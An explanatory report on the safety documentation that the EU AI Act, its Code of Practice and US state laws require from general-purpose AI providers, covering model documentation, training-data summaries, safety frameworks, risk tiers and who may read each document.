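# Safety documentation required from general-purpose AI providers: what it contains, who may read it and what stays confidential

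## Which safety documents must AI providers produce, and where did these duties come from?

A general-purpose AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can do many different tasks, and other companies can build it into their own products. Developers have published descriptions of their models for years, choosing the form and length themselves. The European Union has legally required some of this documentation since August 2025, and California has since January 2026. New York will do so from January 2027. The documents cover how a company manages severe risks, how it built a model and from what data, what its tests found, and what went wrong after release. Companies send some documents in full to a regulator, give some to business customers, and publish some on a website.

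The EU's AI Act, a regulation in force since August 2024, contains the most detailed rules. The European Commission's AI Office supervises the companies that build general-purpose models.

### Which companies and models the rules cover

The Act's definition covers models that display "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into a variety of other systems, according to Latham & Watkins' law firm guide *EU AI Act* (2025). The full wording, which the non-profit Future of Life Institute reproduces, excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market.

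"Significant generality" is hard to measure, so the European Commission uses the amount of computation in training as a proxy, counted in floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications). In its guidance, it treats a model as general-purpose if training took more than 10^23 of these operations and the model can generate language, or generate images or video from text. Training a model with one billion parameters on a large dataset typically takes about that many. The threshold is a rule of thumb, so a model above it may be too narrow to qualify, and one below it may be general enough.

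The duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a general-purpose AI model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. A company in San Francisco or Hangzhou is a provider if it offers its model in the EU through a download, a cloud service, an app or an API (an interface through which other software sends requests to the model). The Commission considers a company that adapts somebody else's model a provider only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original, and even then the company has to document only its own changes. For an original that took 10^25 operations, the adaptation would have to take more than 3.3 × 10^24, far beyond ordinary fine-tuning. The Commission will enforce the AI Act on the basis of these readings, but they do not bind the Court of Justice of the EU, which has final authority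 to interpret the Act.

Providers of models with systemic risk have heavier duties. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and that has a significant impact on the EU market because of the model's reach or because of foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The European Commission's press release *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation among its examples.

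The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities once its training has taken more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as having them, on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. A provider whose model reaches or will reach the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, and may argue in the notification that the model is not among the most advanced. The extra duties apply from the moment the model crosses the threshold. If the Commission accepts the provider's argument, they end when it informs the provider.

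The 10^25 threshold still stands. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the figure, which dates from 2023, and that tens of models would probably pass it within months. The Commission had not committed to a change. In July the EU amended the AI Act through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, but the amended official text of the European Commission's *Article 51* keeps the same threshold. That article also requires the Commission to adjust the threshold when technology makes this necessary. Until it does, providers well behind the leaders may have to produce documents that lawmakers designed for the leaders, unless they persuade the Commission, one model at a time, that the duties should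 not apply.

The US state laws set their compute threshold ten times higher than the EU's. They define a frontier developer as a company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and they reserve the heaviest duties for "large" frontier developers, which also have more than $500 million in annual revenue. A company whose biggest model took 5 × 10^25 operations to train can therefore be required to produce the full set of EU risk documents while having no duties under these state laws.

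### The five kinds of document

The table uses the EU's rules as its frame and adds California where the reader differs.

| Document | Purpose | Main reader | Who owes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Explain how the company assesses and limits severe risks across its models | AI Office; in California, the public | Providers of models with systemic risk; large frontier developers |
| Report on one model | Give the risks, tests and safeguards of a single model before release | AI Office (as the Model Report); in California, the public (as the transparency report) | Providers of models with systemic risk; frontier developers |
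| Model documentation | Describe how the model works and how the provider built it | AI Office on request; downstream providers | Every provider in the EU, apart from some open-source ones |
| Training-data summary | Outline the content that went into training | The public | Every provider in the EU |
| Incident report | Alert authorities to serious incidents and possible corrective measures | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities; in California, a state emergency office | Providers of models with systemic risk; frontier developers |

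In Europe, the AI Act requires model documentation, the training-data summary and incident reports, but it has no article on safety frameworks or Model Reports. For models with systemic risk, it requires providers to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate the risks, report incidents and protect the model against theft, but it largely leaves open how they document the risks. The framework and the Model Report come from the Code of Practice, a set of voluntary commitments that the Commission published in July 2025. In the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, which reproduces those commitments, the framework covers the company's whole risk management process, while the Model Report applies that process to one model and must exist before the model goes on the market. California requires a safety framework by statute.

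### Why different readers get different versions

The AI Office receives the most documentation. Companies that follow the Code give the Office their complete, unredacted framework within five business days of confirming it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). They also send it the Model Report, but they provide model documentation only when the Office asks. National authorities must request information through the AI Office, and they can do so only when they strictly need it for their own supervision, for instance to check a high-risk system that one company has built on another company's model.

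Providers must tell downstream providers, the companies that build somebody else's model into their own AI systems, what the model can and cannot do, what inputs it accepts, how to connect it, and enough about its training data for them to meet their own duties under the Act. They must provide this information without waiting for a request. Under the Code, they also answer requests for further relevant information within 14 days. Latham & Watkins reads the rules as letting providers protect trade secrets and other confidential information when they answer.

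In the EU, the public has the weakest claim to these documents, though it is entitled to the training-data summary. Signatories of the Code also publish summaries of their framework and Model Reports, but only where necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk. The Code encourages them to consider publishing parts of the model documentation too.

The same information can therefore be required for one audience and withheld from another. The AI Office needs to know how much computing was used in training to tell whether a model has crossed the 10^25 threshold, so this figure belongs in the documentation for authorities, along with energy consumption. A firm building a customer-service chatbot doesn't need the computing figure for that purpose, and neither item is on the European Commission's list of what downstream providers must get. A competitor could use the computing figure to estimate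 what the model cost and how efficiently its maker trains. A regulator judging a safeguard against biological misuse wants test results that show exactly how testers got around it, but those details would also help anyone hoping to do the same.

If a provider releases an open-source model under a genuinely free licence and publishes its weights (the numbers that training produces), architecture and usage information, it need not prepare the documentation for authorities or downstream providers, because much of what they need is already public. It must still have a copyright policy and publish the training-data summary. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

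*Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that Meta had released its model Muse Wonder without saying whether it would publish the weights. Constantin wrote that what Meta owes under the AI Act depends on this choice, which is true only if the model has no systemic risk. Meta claims that Muse Wonder matches ChatGPT and Claude on coding and professional work. A model that good would very likely count among the most advanced, and Meta would then owe the full documentation with or without open weights.

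### From voluntary promises to legal duties

In 2019 Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed that developers attach a "model card" to each trained model, a short document describing the model's intended uses and how well it performs for different groups of people. Developers of large language models later expanded this into the system card, a much longer public document that also covers tests for dangerous capabilities and the safeguards against them. No law required system cards, and companies could leave out whatever they wished.

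Safety frameworks came later, and AI companies wrote the first ones themselves. Anthropic published one in September 2023 and OpenAI in December. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each framework was to set the level at which a severe risk would become intolerable, and the companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Nobody had the power to penalise a company that missed the deadline or wrote a vague framework.

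The EU began turning these habits into a compliance system in July 2024. By the European Commission's account, thirteen independent experts led the drafting of the Code of Practice, over three rounds of consultation with more than 1,400 participants and 1,600 written submissions. California's legislature took up the same company practice in 2025 and made publication compulsory. The main dates are these:

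- **2 August 2025:** the EU duties begin for models that providers newly place on the market.
- **1 January 2026:** California's law takes effect.
- **2 August 2026:** the Commission can enforce the EU duties, including with fines.
- **1 January 2027:** New York's law takes effect.
- **2 August 2027:** models that were already on the EU market before August 2025 must comply.

In the year between the first EU date and enforcement, the AI Office treated companies that had signed the Code but not yet carried out all of it as acting in good faith. The Office was already receiving information from providers and discussing their risk practices with them, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The Digital Omnibus postponed the Act's rules on high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and later, but enforcement for general-purpose models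 began on schedule.

The US federal government still relies on voluntary commitments. In late September 2026, the heads of Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies signed a White House pledge to keep their AI in check. Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026) notes that the pledge has no legal force, while in the EU the same companies can face fines for breaking the rules.

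### What signing the Code of Practice changes

Signing the Code is voluntary. The Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, endorsed it on 1 August 2025 as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance with the Act. The AI Office focuses on whether signatories keep the Code's commitments, so they do not have to design and defend their own method of demonstrating compliance. However, the Code's objectives state that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance", and Latham & Watkins note that signatories can still be fined, although the AI Office will take their commitments into account when setting the amount.

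A provider that does not sign the Code has the same duties under the Act. It must explain to the AI Office how its own measures fulfil them, and the Commission then judges whether the explanation is good enough. The law firm Latham & Watkins thinks the Office may, for practical reasons, expect standards comparable to the Code's. It adds that holding non-signatories to the Code itself would undermine the Code's voluntary nature.

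The argument over signing the Code has largely been about whether it adds to the Act's obligations. The Commission maintains that it does not. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that Meta would not sign because the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act's scope. The Commission is formally right, since the Code does not bind companies that have not signed it. Kaplan's complaint has more force in practice, because the Code requires a Model Report that the Act does not prescribe, and a company that does not sign must still give the AI Office comparable assurance by other means.

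Euronews reported that 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code on the day it was endorsed (Kroet, 2025). By September 2026 the list had shrunk to 21 full signatories, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The best known are Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The others are AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER. Many of these others are small firms for which the safety chapter has little relevance, because it covers only models with systemic risk. The Commission's statement that most providers of the most advanced models have signed is therefore a better measure of the Code's reach than the number of signatories.

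Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. The list of signatories does not include Meta, or DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, which build leading Chinese models. If these companies place a general-purpose model on the EU market, they must show the AI Office in their own way that they meet all the duties that apply to it.

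## What must every general-purpose AI provider document in the EU?

Article 53 of the AI Act applies to every provider of a general-purpose model, with or without systemic risk. Point (a) requires a technical file on the model, its training and its testing, which the AI Office and national authorities can request. Annex XI lists the file's minimum contents. Point (b) requires information for downstream providers, and Annex XII lists the minimum that information must include. Point (c) requires a copyright policy, which sets rules for the company and does not describe the model. Point (d) requires a public summary of the training content.

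The 2026 omnibus did not change these rules, and the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 53*, which includes the omnibus, marks no change to the article. The omnibus did change the Code's legal status. The Commission could previously approve a code through a formal legal act, but the European Parliament and Council removed that power, reasoning that codes have limited legal effect and create no presumption of compliance. The Commission now assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes the assessment. Providers can still rely on an adequate code, so signatories will notice no difference when they fill in their documentation.

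### The Model Documentation Form

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani) combines the two annexes into a single form. Each field has three boxes beside it showing whether the information is for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream providers. Signatories can fill in the form or record the same information in another way.

The *Model Documentation Form* begins with the provider's legal name, the model's name and versions, its release dates worldwide and in the EU, and any earlier general-purpose model that it modifies. All three readers get this information. The authorities also get evidence that a copy of the model is genuine, such as a cryptographic hash (a short code that changes if the file changes).

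The provider describes the model's architecture in about 20 words, and "a transformer architecture" is enough. Both the authorities and downstream providers receive this description, along with the types of input and output that the model handles. Only the authorities receive a further 100 words on the main design choices. They also receive a list of the channels through which the model is available in the EU, the level of access each one gives, and a link to the licence. Downstream providers receive a list of the channels open to them and the type of licence that applies.

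All three readers receive the acceptable use policy, about 200 words on intended or prohibited uses, and up to 300 words on the kinds of AI system the model can be built into, or those it should not be. Only downstream providers are told how to connect the model and what hardware and software it needs. The training description goes only to the authorities, with about 400 words on the main stages and what the model optimises for, and 200 on why the company made its key choices.

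All readers of the documentation learn the types of data used (text, images and so on), its broad origins, and how the provider cleaned and processed it. The provider indicates the origins by ticking boxes for web crawling, public datasets, private datasets, user data, synthetic data (generated by AI models) and other means. The authorities also learn how the provider obtained and selected the data, how much there was, which languages, regions and subjects it covers, and how the provider checked for bias and for unsuitable sources, such as those containing child sexual abuse material.

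Only the authorities receive the computing and energy figures, which cover training time, the number of operations, the megawatt-hours used in training, and the computing the finished model needs for a benchmark task. A provider may enter "N/A" for energy if it cannot make an estimate because a hardware or cloud supplier has not given it critical information, but it should state what is missing.

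The form's recommended lengths add up to about 3,000 words. An official can learn from the form what kind of model the company made and roughly how, but could not reconstruct the training from it.

### One model, four readers

Suppose a company offers a language model through an API without releasing its weights. The model has 32 billion parameters and was trained on 8.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), using 1,100 megawatt-hours of electricity. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, so this model took about 1.6 × 10^24 operations. That is above the 10^23 mark for general-purpose models and below the 10^25 threshold for systemic risk.

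| | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 3.2 × 10^10 | 15 to 50 billion | 15 to 50 billion | Nothing |
| Amount of training data | 8.4 × 10^12 tokens | 8 × 10^12 tokens | Nothing beyond the public range | 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens |
| Data sources | Broad origins; how the company obtained, selected and processed the data | Same as the AI Office | Broad origins; how the company processed the data | Names of large public datasets and the most-scraped websites; descriptions of other sources |
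| Training computation | 1.6 × 10^24 operations | 10^24 operations | Nothing | Nothing |
| Training energy | 1,100 MWh, with the method | 1,100 MWh, with the method | Nothing | Nothing |

The AI Office gets the most precise figures because it has to check the threshold. The public range for training data is so wide that it would also include a model trained on two billion tokens. A downstream provider that combines this range with the parameter band can work out only that training took between 9 × 10^19 and 3 × 10^24 operations, assuming one pass through the data.

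The public summary, however, is more specific about data sources than the file for the authorities, because the form has no field for the names of datasets or websites.

The European Commission's *Annex XII* includes "the architecture and number of parameters" in the minimum information for downstream providers, but the form gives them only a range for the number of parameters. A downstream provider could argue that it is entitled to the exact number, though probably few would need it.

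### Requests, updates and retention

According to Oliver and Bommasani, each AI Office request for information from the form will state its legal basis and purpose, and will cover only the items that the Office strictly needs for its tasks at that time. The same limits apply when the Office asks on behalf of a national authority. An authority checking a recruitment tool built on another company's model could probably justify asking about bias in the training data, but would struggle to explain why it needed the energy figure. The Office sets a deadline for the reply in each request. The confidentiality duties of Article 78 cover whatever the authorities receive.

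Signatories publish contact details for requests from the Office and from downstream providers. The 14-day limit for answering downstream providers applies only to information that is not in the form and that they need in order to understand the model or comply with the Act. Signatories can take longer in exceptional circumstances.

Signatories to the Code update the documentation when relevant facts change, including when they release a new version of the model. They keep earlier versions until ten years after the model went on the market, so an investigator can see what the company had recorded at the time. Article 53 requires only that companies keep the documents up to date. The 14-day and ten-year periods come from the Code, and a company that has not signed it can propose other arrangements.

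The Commission can update both annexes as technology changes, without a new law from Parliament and Council. It can also prescribe how providers measure computing and energy use. Where it has not, each provider describes its own method, so two companies' energy figures may not be comparable.

### The public summary of training content

The public summary of training content is for people outside the industry, such as a newspaper publisher who wants to know whether a company trained a model on its articles. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) also cites interests in privacy, research and competition. The summary covers every stage of training, from initial training to fine-tuning, and includes material that copyright does not protect. It need not cover documents that a finished model retrieves while answering, unless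 the model is also trained on them.

How much the company must disclose depends on where the data came from:

- For free, publicly available datasets, it names and links every "large" one, meaning one that holds more than 3% of all the public data of that type used in training. If 5 trillion of the example model's tokens came from public datasets, the company would name each one above 150 billion tokens and describe the others in general terms.
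- For data under a commercial licence from rightsholders, it discloses only that such licences exist and whether they cover text, images, audio or video. The publishers' names can stay secret.
- For other private datasets, it gives the names of the main ones if they are already publicly known, and otherwise a general description.
- For websites that it scraped itself, it describes its crawlers, the collection period and the kinds of site, and lists the top 10% of domain names by amount of content. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.
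- For user data, it states whether it trained on people's conversations with its models or on data from its other services, and describes those services.
- For synthetic data, it names the general-purpose models that produced it if they are on the market, and gives information about any others.

The company also describes how it respected website owners' refusals of text and data mining, and how it removed illegal content.

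The rule on listing domain names has a large gap. A snapshot of Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, counts as a public dataset, so a company that uses one names the archive but does not have to list its websites. A company that collected the same pages with its own crawler would have to list the biggest sites. Small websites are unlikely to appear in either company's summary. The Commission recommends but does not require that providers tell rightsholders, on request, whether they scraped a particular domain. A novelist cannot learn from the summary whether a given book was in the data. The Commission considered that listing individual works would go beyond a "summary", and the AI Office does not check work by work.

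The provider must publish the summary by the time the model goes on the EU market, on its website and wherever it offers the model to the public. If further training changes the content, the provider updates the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is material. Providers of models from before August 2025 may leave gaps if they explain why they cannot reasonably recover the information.

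Early compliance was poor. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for summaries in January 2026, when the duty to publish them had applied to new models for five months but the Commission could not yet enforce it. They found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI, and four from smaller developers: Hugging Face, the Swiss AI Initiative, the Polish project SpeakLeash and Bria AI. They also assessed a Microsoft document for its Phi-4 model that resembled the template but did not carry its title.

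Blankvoort and colleagues scored the five documents on 242 points. The Swiss summary, for the Apertus models, came first with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Microsoft's document got 33% for transparency and 25% for usefulness. In response to the template's question about public data, Microsoft wrote that it follows the law on personal information. The scores measure how clear, complete and usable each document is. The researchers could not check whether the documents were true because they had no access to the training data. Bria AI scored 95% for usefulness partly because it used only licensed data, for which the template requires very little information. Small teams with far fewer lawyers than Google completed the template, so its difficulty is a weak excuse for the large companies. Those companies may have had more to lose, since a list of sources can help rightsholders sue.

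### The open-source exemption

The open-source exemption from the technical file and the downstream information depends on both the licence and what the provider publishes. The licence must allow anyone to access, use, modify and distribute the model, so a licence that lets people run the model but not share modified versions does not qualify. *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, a commentary by the law firm Freshfields, describes the Commission's conditions as stringent. They include a ban on monetising the model.

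Publishing a model only partly replaces documenting it. If the company in the example released its model openly, anybody could count the 32 billion parameters, but nobody could tell from the download how much energy or exactly how much data the training used. Even with the exemption, the company would still have to cooperate with the Commission and national authorities.

The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. Outsiders can test a model whose weights are public, but they cannot learn from the weights what the developer found in its own tests or why it considered release acceptable. The developer cannot recall the weights once people have downloaded them, and users can remove safeguards by training the model further. Missing documentation does little harm when a model has modest capabilities, but the authorities need it when a model might help somebody make a biological weapon,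 even if the model is free.

### What the form leaves out about safety

The fields on the form closest to safety cover acceptable uses, illegal material in the training data, and bias. The form has no field for tests of dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. It also has no field for attempts to get past the safeguards, protection of the weights against theft, or incidents after release.

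Annex XI has two sections. The first applies to every provider and corresponds to the form. The second applies only to models with systemic risk. It requires providers to describe in detail how they evaluated the model and what they found, any adversarial testing (in which testers try to make the model misbehave), and changes to the model such as alignment and fine-tuning. Where applicable, they must also explain how the software components fit together. The Code covers these extra records in its safety and security chapter.

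The split does not quite match Article 53, which requires every provider's technical file to include "the results of its evaluation". The form has no field for those results, so a provider of an ordinary model that only fills in the form may hold less than the article requires, even though the Commission has endorsed the Code. Such a provider would be wise to keep its test results too, since the AI Office can request additional information that it needs for its work. For a model with systemic risk, test results alone would not be enough, because the Office also has to judge which risks the company considered, how much risk it was willing to accept, and what it would do if the model exceeded that level.

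## What must a safety and security framework contain?

Under the Code, companies decide how much risk they will accept before they have a finished model to judge. They write these limits, and their plans for a model that exceeds them, into their safety framework. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out its contents in Measure 1.1 of the safety and security chapter. Besides a general description of the company's current and planned risk management, the framework has to cover:

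- the points in a model's life at which the company will run extra tests, and why it chose them
- how the company decides whether a risk is acceptable, including its risk tiers (levels of dangerous capability)
- the safeguards it would need at each tier
- forecasts of when one of its models will pass the highest tier reached so far
- whether and how governments and other outsiders influence its decisions to go ahead
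- who in the company is responsible for what
- how the company updates the framework.

The Code does not prescribe a format or length. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, has published a template, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), that shows what a complete document could look like. The template, last updated in November 2025, has eight parts: risk assessment, safeguards, standards for testing, monitoring after release, Model Reports, responsibilities, transparency and updates. Some passages are ready to use, and others are blanks for the company to fill in. METR doubts that the text is state of the art or would reduce risks to an acceptable level, but the template is useful because it turns the Code's general terms into specific promises.

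### When the company tests

In a full risk assessment, the company identifies the risks from a model, analyses each one, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again. It must complete this process at least once before the model goes on the market.

A model can become dangerous while it is still in training, so the Code also requires lighter tests, which can be automated, at "trigger points" that the company chooses. The company can define these points by time, training computation, stage of development or the number of people with access.

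METR would have the company test the model each time the effective computing used in training doubles, which means three tests between 10^25 and 10^26 operations (effective computing also counts gains from better algorithms). The company would also test after each later phase of training, and before it gives the model to new teams, connects it to new tools or uses it to run important internal operations. At each of these trigger points, the company checks which risk tier the model is in. The Code also requires a reason for each choice of trigger point, and METR leaves those reasons for the company to write.

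### Risk tiers and acceptable risk

Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. For each, it must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier higher than the model has reached. For any other systemic risk it identifies, it may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

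Requiring a company to define a risk tier that its models have not yet reached makes it plan for a more dangerous model before it has one to sell. Otherwise, the company could put off working out its safeguards until it had spent heavily on training, when a delay would cost the most.

METR's cyber tiers, for example, are defined by measurable performance. A model reaches the first tier when it succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours, and the second when it does so at 40-hour challenges. At the second tier, the company must protect the model against theft by sophisticated state attackers and restrict its most dangerous functions to users who have passed checks such as background screening.

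A model that reaches a high tier may still be acceptable if the safeguards are good enough. The company has to judge the risks both separately and together. It must also leave a safety margin in case the model improves after testing, the testers failed to bring out its full ability, or users find a way around the safeguards.

If the company concludes that a risk is unacceptable, or soon will be, it must address that risk before it continues to develop, release or use the model. Samwald and colleagues include restricting access, withdrawing the model and recalling it among the possible steps. The company then repeats the assessment.

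### A biological-risk tier, step by step

A model reaches METR's tier for chemical and biological weapons if it can give non-experts expert-level, interactive guidance that makes them significantly more likely to succeed in developing, acquiring or using a weapon that could kill more than 100 people.

Nobody can directly test whether a model helps people make a weapon, because the test would involve teaching them to make one. Developers instead use proxy benchmarks, which are harmless tasks that call for similar knowledge. METR sets its threshold by comparison with three models from 2025: Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. Their developers added safeguards as a precaution because they could not rule out that the models had reached a comparable level. METR presumes that any model with similar scores has reached the threshold, unless better evidence, such as a study of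 novices working in a real laboratory, shows otherwise.

Suppose those older models scored about 60% on a benchmark of laboratory troubleshooting. A company sets its own line at 50%, in case its testers have missed some of the model's ability. Its new model scores 54%. The model did worse than the older ones, but the company treats it as having reached the tier. The safeguards then depend on the stage of the model's life:

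- To delay reaching the tier at all, the company removes hazardous chemical and biological material from the training data.
- Before development begins, an independent party confirms that security is strong enough to stop most attackers from stealing the model's weights. The standard is the third of five security levels defined by RAND, a US research institute.
- Before release, the company trains the model to refuse dangerous requests and filters both what users type and what the model produces. Only users whose identity it has checked get the advanced chemical and biological functions. The company also monitors use, bans people who try to build weapons, and may report them to the police.
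- Also before release, testers spend thousands of hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single trick that defeats the safeguards on every question. The company goes ahead only if they do not find one.
- The company does not publish the weights of a model in this tier.

The test is the weakest step, because a model can do well on written troubleshooting and still be of little help to someone who has never handled a cell culture. METR's presumption puts the burden of this uncertainty on the company, which seems right when the possible harm is so large. A company could also choose an easier benchmark or a higher line, and the Code would allow this if the company could justify the choice.

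A company whose models have already reached this tier needs a higher one. METR suggests that one tier might cover help for novices and another might cover help for experts.

### Forecasts and outside influence

Some safeguards in the example must be in place before development begins, when there is no model to test, so the company needs a forecast to prepare them in time. For each risk with tiers, the Code requires the company to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a set of probabilities, such as a 50% chance within a year and 90% within two. The company explains its assumptions and uncertainties, and may draw on surveys or on forecasts made with other companies.

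Warnings that a model is nearing a risk threshold can come very late. On 18 August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's Astra model had come close to the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capabilities. Two weeks later, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model had met it. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. Two weeks would leave a regulator little time to respond. A forecast filed a year earlier could have helped the AI Office prepare, even if its timing was off by several months.

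The rule on outside influence is weaker. The company must say whether input from governments or other outsiders affects its decisions to proceed and, if so, by what process, but it may answer that no outsider has any influence. The rule does not cover the findings of external evaluators, which other parts of the Code address.

### Who is responsible for what

The framework must also explain how the company divides four responsibilities under Commitment 8.

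Oversight means supervising the company's risk management as a whole, usually through a committee of the board. Ownership means managing the risks day to day, which is the job of the executives whose work creates them, such as the head of research. Support and monitoring means helping those executives assess risks and checking how well they do it. A chief risk officer could take this on, but an executive who also runs research or product development should not. Assurance means giving the board an independent opinion on whether the company's risk management works as a whole, for instance through an internal audit team.

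In the biological example, the head of research would be responsible for the risk from the new model. The risk officer would make sure the tests took place and nobody changed the 50% threshold after seeing the score. Internal auditors would check whether the company had kept its promises about filters and security. The board committee would hear from all of them.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published in October 2026, examines how to interpret these rules. It concentrates on Measure 8.1, which creates the four responsibilities and which it finds most in need of clarification. The study starts with the ordinary meaning of the words, then considers the surrounding text, related law and the purpose of the rule. It also applies two general principles of EU law, proportionality (a duty should not go further than its aim requires)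 and *effet utile* (a rule should have a practical effect). The study compares the Code with good practice in other safety-critical industries, and turns the results into priorities for providers and a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1.

Proportionality would probably allow a company with 40 employees to combine roles that Google would give to separate departments, but *effet utile* would count against a company that appoints a risk officer without giving that person any staff or access to test results. Measure 8.2 supports this conclusion because it requires companies to give the people responsible for managing risk enough staff, money, information and computing power. Measure 8.3 also requires companies to promote a healthy risk culture, in which those people take a reasoned and balanced approach to risk.

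Assurance is probably the hardest of the four to set up. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) notes that the Code lets companies choose who provides assurance and how to organise it. Internal audit dates from the 1930s, but independent checks in AI companies still mostly cover narrow technical areas. A company might therefore know very little about whether its executives follow the framework, even if it knows a lot about whether its filters work. The scoring system in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) covers similar roles, including a risk officer with sufficient resources, an internal audit function and a board-level risk committee.

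### Updates and the yearly assessment

Measure 1.3 requires companies to keep the framework up to date. They must give each update a version number, a date and a changelog of what changed and why. If a company raises a threshold shortly before releasing a model that would have crossed the old one, it must record this in the changelog.

The company must also assess the framework at least every 12 months, counted from the model's release. It must do so sooner if it has reason to believe that the framework is no longer adequate or that the company is not following it. Such reasons include a serious incident or near miss, even one involving a similar model from another company, and safeguards that have become less effective.

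In the assessment, the company checks whether the framework suits its current models and will suit those it expects to have over the next 12 months. It also checks whether it has followed its own rules. It must record every breach since the last assessment, give the reasons, and plan how to fix anything that could lead to further breaches.

The assessment's written record of breaches would be valuable to a regulator, but the Code does not clearly require signatories to share it. Measure 1.4 requires them to send the AI Office the framework and its updates but does not mention the assessment, so the Office may have to ask for it.

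### How OpenAI's framework fits the Code

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) is both the public summary of its EU framework and its framework under California law. The table compares it with the Code's requirements.

| The Code requires | OpenAI's public document |
|---|---|
| Trigger points for lighter tests | Tests "may" follow the release of an updated model or a material change in risk |
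| Measurable risk tiers | Three tiers each for cyber offence, weapons and loss of control; none for harmful manipulation |
| Safeguards for each tier | A general account of safeguards, not divided by tier |
| Forecasts of higher tiers | None |
| Process for outside input | Outside experts may advise the company's Safety Advisory Group |
| Four responsibilities | The board of OpenAI Ireland has oversight; the document assigns none of the other three by name |
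| Updates and assessment | A public changelog within 30 days of a material update; an assessment at least every 12 months |

The AI Office receives OpenAI's full framework, which may well contain the forecasts and the safeguards for each tier, so the gaps do not prove that OpenAI has broken the Code.

The biological tiers resemble METR's. A model is in Tier 2 if it gives people with basic technical training meaningfully more help in creating known biological or chemical threats than the tools available in 2021. A model is in Tier 3 if it helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can make a biological agent from start to finish without human intervention when connected to laboratory equipment. As a safety margin, OpenAI has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence.

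Harmful manipulation is a harder case. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and thinks monitoring after release works better than testing before it. This argument has some merit, because the success of a propaganda campaign depends heavily on who spreads it and where. But the Code requires tiers for this risk and allows no alternative. Nobody seems to have a good way to measure the risk yet. METR left this tier blank in its August 2025 draft, with a note that a developer should define a measurable one.

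OpenAI has a second set of terms in its older, voluntary *Preparedness Framework*, where it promises not to release a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. Astra met the next threshold up, "Critical". Anthropic, in *Voluntary Commitments*, likewise separates its legal compliance framework from its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. Keeping two documents lets a company promise more than the law requires without making the extra promises part of its legal compliance, but readers have to work out which thresholds count for the regulator.

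OpenAI's description of the Critical threshold closely matches Tier 3, the highest tier for cyber offence in the May document. The Code requires a cyber tier that has not yet been reached, so if Astra is in Tier 3, OpenAI would have to add a fourth tier and say what safeguards it would need there.

### Companies set their own limits

The system's main weakness is that each company decides how much risk is acceptable. The Code requires companies to define risk tiers and stay within their limits, but it sets no probability of disaster at which a company must stop. METR's biological tier starts at 100 deaths. OpenAI's definition of systemic risk includes incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Both thresholds measure severity, and OpenAI's document gives no acceptable probability for such an incident. The Code requires companies to estimate probability as well as severity,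 but lets them do it in words, such as "unlikely", so a company can declare a risk acceptable without giving a number.

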